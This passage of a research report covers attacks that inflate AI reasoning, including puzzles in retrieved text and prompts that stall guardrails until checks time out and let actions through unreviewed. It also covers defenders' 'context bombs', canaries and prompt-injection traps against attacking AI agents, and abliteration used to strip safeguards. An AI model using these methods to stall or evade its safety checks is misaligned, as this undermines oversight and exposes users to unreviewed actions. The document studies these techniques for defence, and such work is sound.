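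The largest increase was 46-fold, when the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 grew from about 160 tokens to 7,440 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, it grew 13-fold, from 570 to 7,150. The puzzle added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the multiple was higher on SQuAD mainly because its questions needed so little reasoning on their own. On MuSR, a set of longer reasoning problems, the highest multiple for any model was 12.

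How hard a problem is for humans doesn't reliably predict how many tokens a model will use on it. Three models used an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models keep reasoning when they can check each small step and go back if it fails.

They also tested coding agents by placing puzzles in files that the agents read while working. Reasoning token use rose to as much as 4.3 times the usual amount for OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 times for Anthropic's Claude Code, and 12.7 times for OpenCode running the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. The paper's summary gives a figure of 17 times, which does not appear in its table of results. All the resulting programs still passed their tests.

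Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, while Claude 3.7, from early 2025, used 1,710. At the paper's price for Fable 5 of $50 per million tokens, 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents, or about $200,000 over a million questions. The trend is less clear for OpenAI's models. On SQuAD, the puzzle multiplied GPT-5's reasoning by 20 and the older o3-mini's by 35.

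None of the three guardrails the researchers tried flagged the puzzles, which contain nothing forbidden. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text worked better, removing all of the slowdown from generic puzzles and most of it from puzzles written to fit the surrounding text. Filtering out irrelevant text stopped the fitted puzzles but not the generic ones. Accuracy appeared to suffer under both defences, but the test was too noisy to show by how much, since the puzzle had seemingly raised accuracy from 60% to 100% when no defence was used.

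A more promising idea, which the paper suggests but doesn't test, is to use only the user's words to decide how much reasoning a question needs, before the model reads anything an outsider could have written.

### Slowing the service for everyone

A person can also directly send a request that takes a lot of computation to answer. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find short prompts, none of them puzzles, that made models write for as long as possible. The search worked against eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, for less than a dollar each. Ordinary hard questions produced long answers from only some models. On the researchers' own test servers, at most ten of the prompts a minute cut output to as little as 1% of normal and made users wait up to 100 times as long for an answer to begin.

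Stopping repetitive answers helped little, because the long answers varied enough to avoid detection. Limiting each answer to 128 tokens kept the service stable, but that would be far too short for most users. Giving each request a turn of about 1,000 tokens before moving to the next also worked, but it slowed service for legitimate users who need long answers. Several attackers at once could still cause long queues.

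*NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that no special search is needed, because ordinary-looking requests for impractical, meaningless tasks also made a wide range of models write far too much. It also found that existing defences had significant limitations.

The damage to other users depends heavily on the software that runs the model. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that earlier attacks of this kind barely delay other users on modern serving software. This software handles many requests together and lets a new one in as soon as another finishes, so short requests don't wait behind long ones. One of the ThinkTrap servers handled requests in order of arrival, which may partly explain its collapse. The same study also describes an attack on the serving software that does delay other users.

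These attacks use up capacity, as a flood of traffic does, without necessarily triggering a defensive response. A chatbot that solves a hidden Sudoku doesn't treat the puzzle as a threat. The puzzle is a decoy in the everyday sense, but it counts as a decoy threat only if the model it slows is checking for threats.

### When the slowed model is a safeguard

*From Shield to Target* tested that case. AI agents increasingly work with a guardrail that reasons about whether each proposed action is safe, then allows or blocks it. The agent has to wait for that decision.

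Ordinary slowdown attacks, including OverThink's puzzles, made the guardrail's reasoning at most 1.2 times as long. The guardrail was only judging the text, so it mostly noted the puzzle without trying to solve it. Text designed for guardrails made the reasoning 13 to 63 times as long by raising more safety questions to consider. This second kind of attack is much closer to a decoy threat, because the guardrail spends its time on dangers suggested by an attacker.

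In one experiment, an agent carried out ten shopping tasks on a mock website with the planted text hidden in its pages. Each check normally took 1.3 seconds. The researchers tested the checks with no time limit and with a 30-second limit, after which the system either allowed or blocked the action.

| Setting | Tasks completed | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s |
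| Attack, no time limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s |
| Attack, allow after 30 s | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s |
| Attack, block after 30 s | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s |

With only ten tasks, small differences in the number completed mean little, so the individual actions are more informative. When the system failed open, the checks on 10 of the 11 steps in the checkout task timed out, and the agent filled in the payment details and placed the order without a review. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions.

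The user had requested the purchase that went unreviewed, so this test disabled the safeguard without getting a real attack past it. The paper also reports that a guardrail in a multi-agent system, weakened in the same way, let through malicious content it would normally block. But it gives no figures for this, and another passage treats such a bypass as only plausible. A full diversion against a guardrail is therefore likely but poorly documented.

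In the same multi-agent system, one check took more than 12 minutes. Other agents sharing the guardrail waited about two minutes for their turn, and the system's throughput fell by 23%.

A prompt injection detector assigned the planted text a near-zero probability of being an attack. The paper also warns that more capable models reason for longer because they follow the text more faithfully. Its results on this point are mixed, since in the shopping test the text slowed GPT-4o-mini 28-fold but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only 7-fold.

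The paper argues that the defender can't win at the time limit, because the attacker benefits whether the agent continues or stops. That is true if one rule has to cover every action, but an agent could continue when an unfinished check concerns scrolling down a page, and stop to ask the user when it concerns a payment or deleting a file. An attacker could still cause delays and extra questions, but couldn't get an order placed just by making the guardrail run past its time limit. If the agent asked too often, though, users might approve its requests out of alert fatigue.

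## Defenders who set off an attacking AI's own safeguards

A defender can stop an AI that is breaking into a company by planting the kind of text that makes an AI malware scanner refuse to continue. The text sets off the attacking AI's own safeguards. In July 2026 the security company Tracebit hid such text in a test network, and several leading models abandoned attacks that they usually completed.

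Intruders already use AI agents. *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, a Tracebit blog post from November 2026, describes ARTEX, a program that gives a team of agents a goal and lets them work out how to reach it. Google's incident responders have seen attackers use it to explore cloud accounts and gain privileges. According to the FBI, some of these intrusions took less than three hours from first targeting to privileged access. A security team with a long alert queue may not react in time, so defenders want to slow agents down as well as detect them.

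### Canaries and the first traps for AI agents

A canary is a planted resource with no legitimate use, such as a fake password or cloud key, that raises an alert when someone touches it. Ordinary work shouldn't involve it, so its alerts are rarely false. Canaries therefore largely avoid the base-rate problem Axelsson described. In one real intrusion, an ARTEX agent produced 240 log events that someone had to pick out from the rest of the logs. A canary would have produced one alert identifying the stolen account.

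A canary isn't a decoy threat by itself, because it looks like an opportunity and doesn't need to alarm anyone. The first traps built for AI attackers also relied on temptation. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, a system that adds fake services to a real machine, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. Once an agent exploits one of them, Mantis hides instructions in the service's reply. Waiting until then confirms that the visitor is hostile, and the researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.

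Mantis has two modes. The passive one leads the agent into an endless series of pointless steps, which wastes the attacker's time and money. The active one gets the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's computer. Mantis was over 95% effective in tests with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Pasquini and colleagues used the active mode only in controlled experiments because breaking into an attacker's machine raises legal and ethical problems. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, says these problems keep such methods from being generally applicable.

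Both modes use prompt injection, so they need the agent to obey planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) mostly avoided prompt injection. They exploited other weaknesses of language models, such as biases and limited memory, to hide real resources, expose agents with planted credentials and trap them in loops. Their 15 techniques protected all 11 practice machines in their tests.

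Tracebit calls its planted text a "context bomb". The text only has to resemble something the model or its provider forbids. Here too, the model doesn't have to obey the text.

### The July 2026 study

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) credits the idea to malware writers who had planted text to provoke refusals in AI scanners. Tracebit built an Amazon cloud account that looked like a company's, with about 300 resources and enough misconfigurations to open ten attack paths. Tracebit gave each agent the keys to an identity with few privileges and told it to explore the account, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible.

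The baseline account had no decoys. The other account was identical except for one fake secret, a canary that contained the text. An agent that read the secret set off an alert, and the text was meant to trigger a refusal or a guardrail. Tracebit scored 152 runs with five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The table gives the averages.

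| Result | No decoy | Canary with context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Agent became administrator | 57% | 5% |
| Administrator with a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Completed any attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Attack paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

The share of Opus runs that gained administrator access fell from 93% to zero. Kimi was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed an attack path still fell from 80% to 22%. Western and Chinese models reacted to different subjects, so a defender has to either guess which models an attacker will use or plant more than one text.

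Text that provoked a refusal in a short prompt mostly failed in the middle of an attack, when the agent had already read tens of thousands of tokens. Tracebit therefore tried many texts and discarded most. The published figures are for the texts it kept, so the same texts would probably do worse against a model they weren't chosen for.

Each of the ten combinations of model and account had about 15 runs. An agent that succeeds 18% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 15 times in a row, so Opus's zero successes don't mean the text always works.

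An agent can also do some damage before it finds the text. In runs with a context bomb, the agent typically got no further than moving between identities or reaching certain protected data before the run ended. The most serious attacks required more exploration, which gave the agent more chances to read the fake secret.

A refusal ends a run, but the attacker can start another. If Kimi's runs were independent, an attacker who launched three would have about an even chance of completing an attack path in at least one. However, every run that completed a path also set off the canary, so the attacker would repeatedly warn the defender.

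Like the string on TomWikiAssist's talk page, the text is meant to stop an agent. In this report's terms, it is a disabling attack carried out by a defender.

### Was it the text or the canary?

In the July comparison, the protected account had both a canary and the forbidden text, while the other account had neither. Tracebit didn't test an account with a canary alone, so the study can't separate their effects. An agent that suspected a decoy might have become more cautious about everything else, even if the decoy contained no forbidden text.

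Tracebit's later tests suggest that the canary contributed little. In an October study, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs in baseline accounts that contained ordinary canaries. In a November test with an ARTEX variant and no canaries, agents reached at least one objective in 58 of 60 runs. The models and setups differed, so these results don't replace the missing comparison, but they make it unlikely that one plain canary would have cut administrator access from 57% to 5%.

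### Models with weaker safeguards

A context bomb works only if the attacking AI has a safeguard to set off. Thinkst, a rival canary maker that had released its own version, calls guardrail triggers "cute" in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) and doesn't expect them to last, because it thinks real attackers will almost certainly use models without guardrails.

As of July, Tracebit hadn't tested models stripped of their safeguards. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes a September test of one. Abliteration edits a model's parameters to make refusals less likely, so it only works on models whose parameters people can download. It doesn't affect guardrails outside the model, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave those out.

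Tracebit gave the July texts to Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable Chinese model, and to an abliterated version from a group called Blackfrost AI. Both continued their attacks. This shows that an attacker may not need abliteration and can instead choose a model on which the texts don't work. Because the unmodified model also ignored the texts, the test doesn't show that abliteration defeats them.

Tracebit then returned to prompt injection. In initial tests, a planted instruction to stop halted both versions. Like Mantis, this defense depends on the agent obeying the planted text, so training against prompt injection could weaken it.

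Stripping a model's safeguards (abliteration) may make it less effective in an attack. Over 82 runs, the original Qwen gained administrator access 20.5% of the time and the abliterated builds 2.3%. Those rates are consistent with 8 of 39 runs and 1 of 43. Tracebit warns that abliteration may not explain the whole gap, since the setups differed in other ways and Blackfrost had added its own standing instructions.

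Thinkst's prediction is already partly right. Tracebit cites leaked chats in which a ransomware group promoted an uncensored Qwen model. But Tracebit also cites a June 2026 report from Anthropic that attackers were using Anthropic's models through Claude Code. A context bomb may stop attackers who rely on commercial models, which are currently among the most capable.

### Nine traps in October

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) uses "context bomb" for nine techniques for influencing an agent's decisions, including fake documents, slow services and false attack paths. In July the term had meant only text that provoked a refusal. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in refusals or provider blocks, so the October results are about deception and can't confirm the July results.

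The company ran 773 tests with seven models, testing each trap alone and then all nine together. An agent had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining privileges. With all nine traps, the average number of objectives reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs and in 13 of 70 runs with the traps. After five minutes, they had reached an objective in 41 of the baseline runs and in none of the runs with the traps.

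Some traps only slowed the agent down. In one, GLM 5.3 wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." Another gave it encrypted material to crack, much as the puzzles in *OverThink* drew models into needless reasoning. GLM 5.3 reached an objective in all ten runs with or without this trap, but the trap raised its average time to the first objective from 4.0 minutes to 31.2.

A delay like that helps if someone responds to the canary's alert within half an hour, but otherwise the attacker still gets in.

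Across the six models with complete records, model costs rose from $1.33 to $31.10 per objective reached. Most of the increase came from agents reaching fewer objectives. Objectives per run fell by a factor of nearly 11, while spending per run a little more than doubled. This split is approximate because the figures cover slightly different sets of models. Even $31 is very little to pay for a company's protected data. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money, and considers it more important to keep them from their objectives altogether.

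### A report that labelled real targets as traps

The trap closest to a decoy threat was a fake report from a penetration test, in which a company pays experts to attack its systems and list the weaknesses. Tracebit's report listed resources that really were vulnerable but labelled them as canaries. For four models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek), the report alone reduced the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the labels and stopped early, leaving the real targets untouched.

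An intruder has good reason to avoid canaries. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a target is a canary, *G* is what the agent gains if it is real, and *L* is what it loses by setting off an alert. Attacking the target is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)G > pL, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If setting off an alert is three times as bad for the agent as reaching a real target is good, the agent should leave alone anything it thinks has more than a 25% chance of being a canary. A believable report can raise its estimate for real targets above that limit. The agents may not have calculated anything like this, but the formula shows why caution about traps can be a weakness. A robotaxi that brakes at the slightest chance of hitting someone is easy to stop for a similar reason.

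This meets all four parts of the test for a diversion. The agent responds to signs of a trap, the defender supplies those signs, the agent loses its best targets by responding, and the defender's data stays safe. The agent's error is a false positive, because it mistakes a real target for a trap. The Athens guard made the opposite mistake when he took a real entry for a faulty door.

The report can also backfire. According to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, another version of the October write-up, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. Tracebit's report named the vulnerable resources, so an agent that doubted the labels had a list of promising targets.

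A real company would also have trouble copying this trap. Tracebit could list the vulnerable resources in a report because it had created them, but a real company could only list weaknesses it knew about, and it should fix those instead. The company could still mislabel its most valuable data, but Tracebit's results don't show how well that would work.

### Are abler models harder to deceive?

Tracebit says more capable models are harder to deceive. With all nine traps in place in October, Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 and GLM in 2. The other four models never did. The traps still raised Astra's average run time from 9 minutes to 81 and its average cost per run from $5.55 to $21.77, and they cut its objectives per run from 2.4 to 1.1.

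In November Tracebit repeated the test with AntiFox, a variant of ARTEX. With the nine traps in place, agents reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs, close to the October share, but the ranking of the models changed.

| Model | October, all nine traps | November, in AntiFox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 | Not included |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | None | 1 of 10 |
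| Kimi | None | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen | None | 2 of 10 |
| DeepSeek | None | 2 of 10 |

Astra went from the most successful model to the only one that never succeeded. With about ten runs each, chance could explain most of the smaller differences, but it can't easily explain a drop from eight successes to none. Lack of skill doesn't explain the drop either, because only 2 of the 60 AntiFox runs without traps failed. The software around a model controls what the model remembers, how it divides the work and when it gives up, so the software may matter as much as the choice of model.

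Building a convincing test was also difficult. Tracebit reports that agents sometimes spotted the fake cloud environment, found footholds left by earlier agents, or completed attacks that its scoring program missed. An agent that realises it is in a test may react to a trap differently than it would in a real company.

### Models that name a trap and attack it anyway

*Honeyquest for LLMs*, a 2026 study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, found a different pattern. The researchers showed 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web server logs, to 21 models. Each model marked the lines it would attack and the lines that looked like traps. The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of 47 people from an earlier study. The company's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises the results.

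The models attacked the traps 78.5% of the time, and the people 37%. Even when a model described something as a likely trap in its reasoning, it attacked it 73% of the time. Across all the models, those that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10% and attacked 68%.

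Decoys also failed to draw the models away from real weaknesses. In the human study, decoys reduced attacks on real weaknesses by 22%, but the models showed no significant reduction because they marked both the bait and the real target. The white paper concludes that companies should use decoys to detect AI attackers and stop relying on decoys for misdirection.

Tracebit's fake report did misdirect agents, but their task was very different from Honeyquest's. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) notes that each Honeyquest model answered a single prompt, without tools or memory. Marking a trap in a list doesn't get an agent caught, so *L* in the formula above was close to zero. An attacker with nothing to lose should try everything that might be real, so "This may be a trap, but it's worth a look" is sensible reasoning under those conditions.

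Tracebit's decoy, a fake report, also made the real weaknesses look like bait. Honeyquest, by contrast, placed attractive bait near real weaknesses and tested whether it drew the attacker's attention. An agent that can pursue many leads at once won't miss a real target by stopping to try a fake one, but it may leave a real target alone if it believes the target is bait.

### Does a warning help the attacker?

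In Tracebit's first study of canaries, which covered 951 runs, telling attacking agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, according to hrbrmstr. The drop was large for Claude Opus 4.7. Honeyquest notes that this conflicts with its own results, in which awareness of traps made almost no difference, and calls for a study to find the cause.

The two results may be compatible. Honeyquest asked every model to look for traps, so all of them had some warning, and measured whether they attacked the traps they noticed. Tracebit compared warned agents with unwarned ones and measured whether the whole attack succeeded. A warning can make an agent do worse by making it hesitate over real targets, without making it better at telling which targets are fake.

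People seem to react the same way. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional testers attacked a network. Those told it might contain deception made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. OpenAI recommended decoys for a similar reason at the Black Hat security conference in 2026, after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tracebit quotes it as saying that an agent would have to wonder whether a stolen credential was usable or would trigger an alert.

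Knowing how to recognise a decoy is much more useful to an attacker than knowing that decoys exist. Cordeiro and colleagues tested three models against honeypots, fake systems that imitate real ones. Some agents received ordinary instructions, while others were also given known signs of these honeypots and how to interpret them. The ordinary agents identified 19% of the honeypots and the informed ones 97%, while false alarms on the real service stayed at 0.7%.

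Both groups encountered the signs about equally often, but the ordinary agents didn't interpret them as deception. A general warning makes agents quicker to suspect deception, whereas the extra instructions made them better at recognizing it.

This is a serious objection to earlier results. Mantis and "Cloak, Honey, Trap" did very well against agents unprepared for deception, and Cordeiro and colleagues argue that future tests should include attackers that expect it. But their own result may not fully apply to canaries, because their honeypots were well-known open-source programs that imitate other systems imperfectly. A fake secret in a real cloud account sits in the same kind of storage as the genuine ones, so an agent has to judge it by its name, contents and position.

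### How attackers could adapt

Tracebit published its July texts so that other defenders could use them. Attackers can also read the texts and remove them before they reach the model, as TomWikiAssist's operator did with Anthropic's string. Defenders can write new texts, but each has to pass the same tests, and Tracebit expects its research to be in models' training data soon.

AI companies could also unintentionally make the July technique stop working. If they adopted guardrails that let a model read a forbidden request without fulfilling it, as malware analysts would like, an attacking agent could also read a context bomb and continue its attack. The companies would then have to recognise the attack itself to stop it. Tracebit couldn't include Anthropic's Fable 5 in its July tests because the model's guardrails blocked the simulated hacking completely.

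Deception that doesn't depend on triggering refusals may work for longer. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare, a system that leads an agent into a fake host run by a language model. On 15 test tasks, no agent exploited the real system in three attempts. Such a trap doesn't have to match the subjects a provider forbids, but it still has to look real to an agent that may have learned to recognize fakes.

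### Harm to a company's own agents

A company's own AI agents can also read a context bomb. Tracebit says that agents approved by their companies are already setting off canaries. This produces a false alarm with an ordinary canary, and a context bomb may also stop the agent mid-task.

In a hypothetical company whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, if one task in 1,000 involves reading the fake secret, the text would interrupt legitimate work about once a day, while a real AI intruder might appear once a year. Tracebit argues that a legitimate agent is more likely to fetch only the secret it needs than to read them all. Security and maintenance agents are exceptions, since their tasks may include reading every secret.

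Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect only models the company doesn't use. This protects the company's own agents but leaves the company open to an attacker who uses the same model as they do. The fake report could also harm the company, because an employee or security agent that believed it might ignore a real vulnerability that the report called a canary.

### What the sellers have tested

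Tracebit sells the defence it tests. Its newsletter announced canaries with context bombs as a product in the same week as the July study, and featured Opus's fall from 93% to 0% instead of the five-model average. The October study describes the company as "naturally biased". No outside group appears to have published a replication of either study.

Competitors' doubts provide a partial check on Tracebit's results. Thinkst doubts that guardrail triggers will keep working, and Horizon3.ai doubts that decoys misdirect AI attackers. Both companies also sell security products, but they have no reason to protect Tracebit's results.

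A more useful test would compare context bombs with a simpler response to the same alert. The attacking AI touched a canary in all 59 AntiFox runs with traps, and for five of the six models the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. In the runs that reached an objective, the median time to the first one was between 12 and 48 minutes. A company that automatically cancelled the stolen credentials at the first canary alert might have stopped many of these attacks without any forbidden text or fake report.

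*Optional Traps* (2026) aims to measure what deception adds to ordinary security measures and to examine whether an alert can lead to fast, narrow enforcement without harming legitimate users. The second question matters because automatic cancellation has the same weakness that Ptacek and Newsham saw in automatic blocking. An intruder who took over an account that an important service relied on could touch a canary on purpose, causing the company to shut down its own service.
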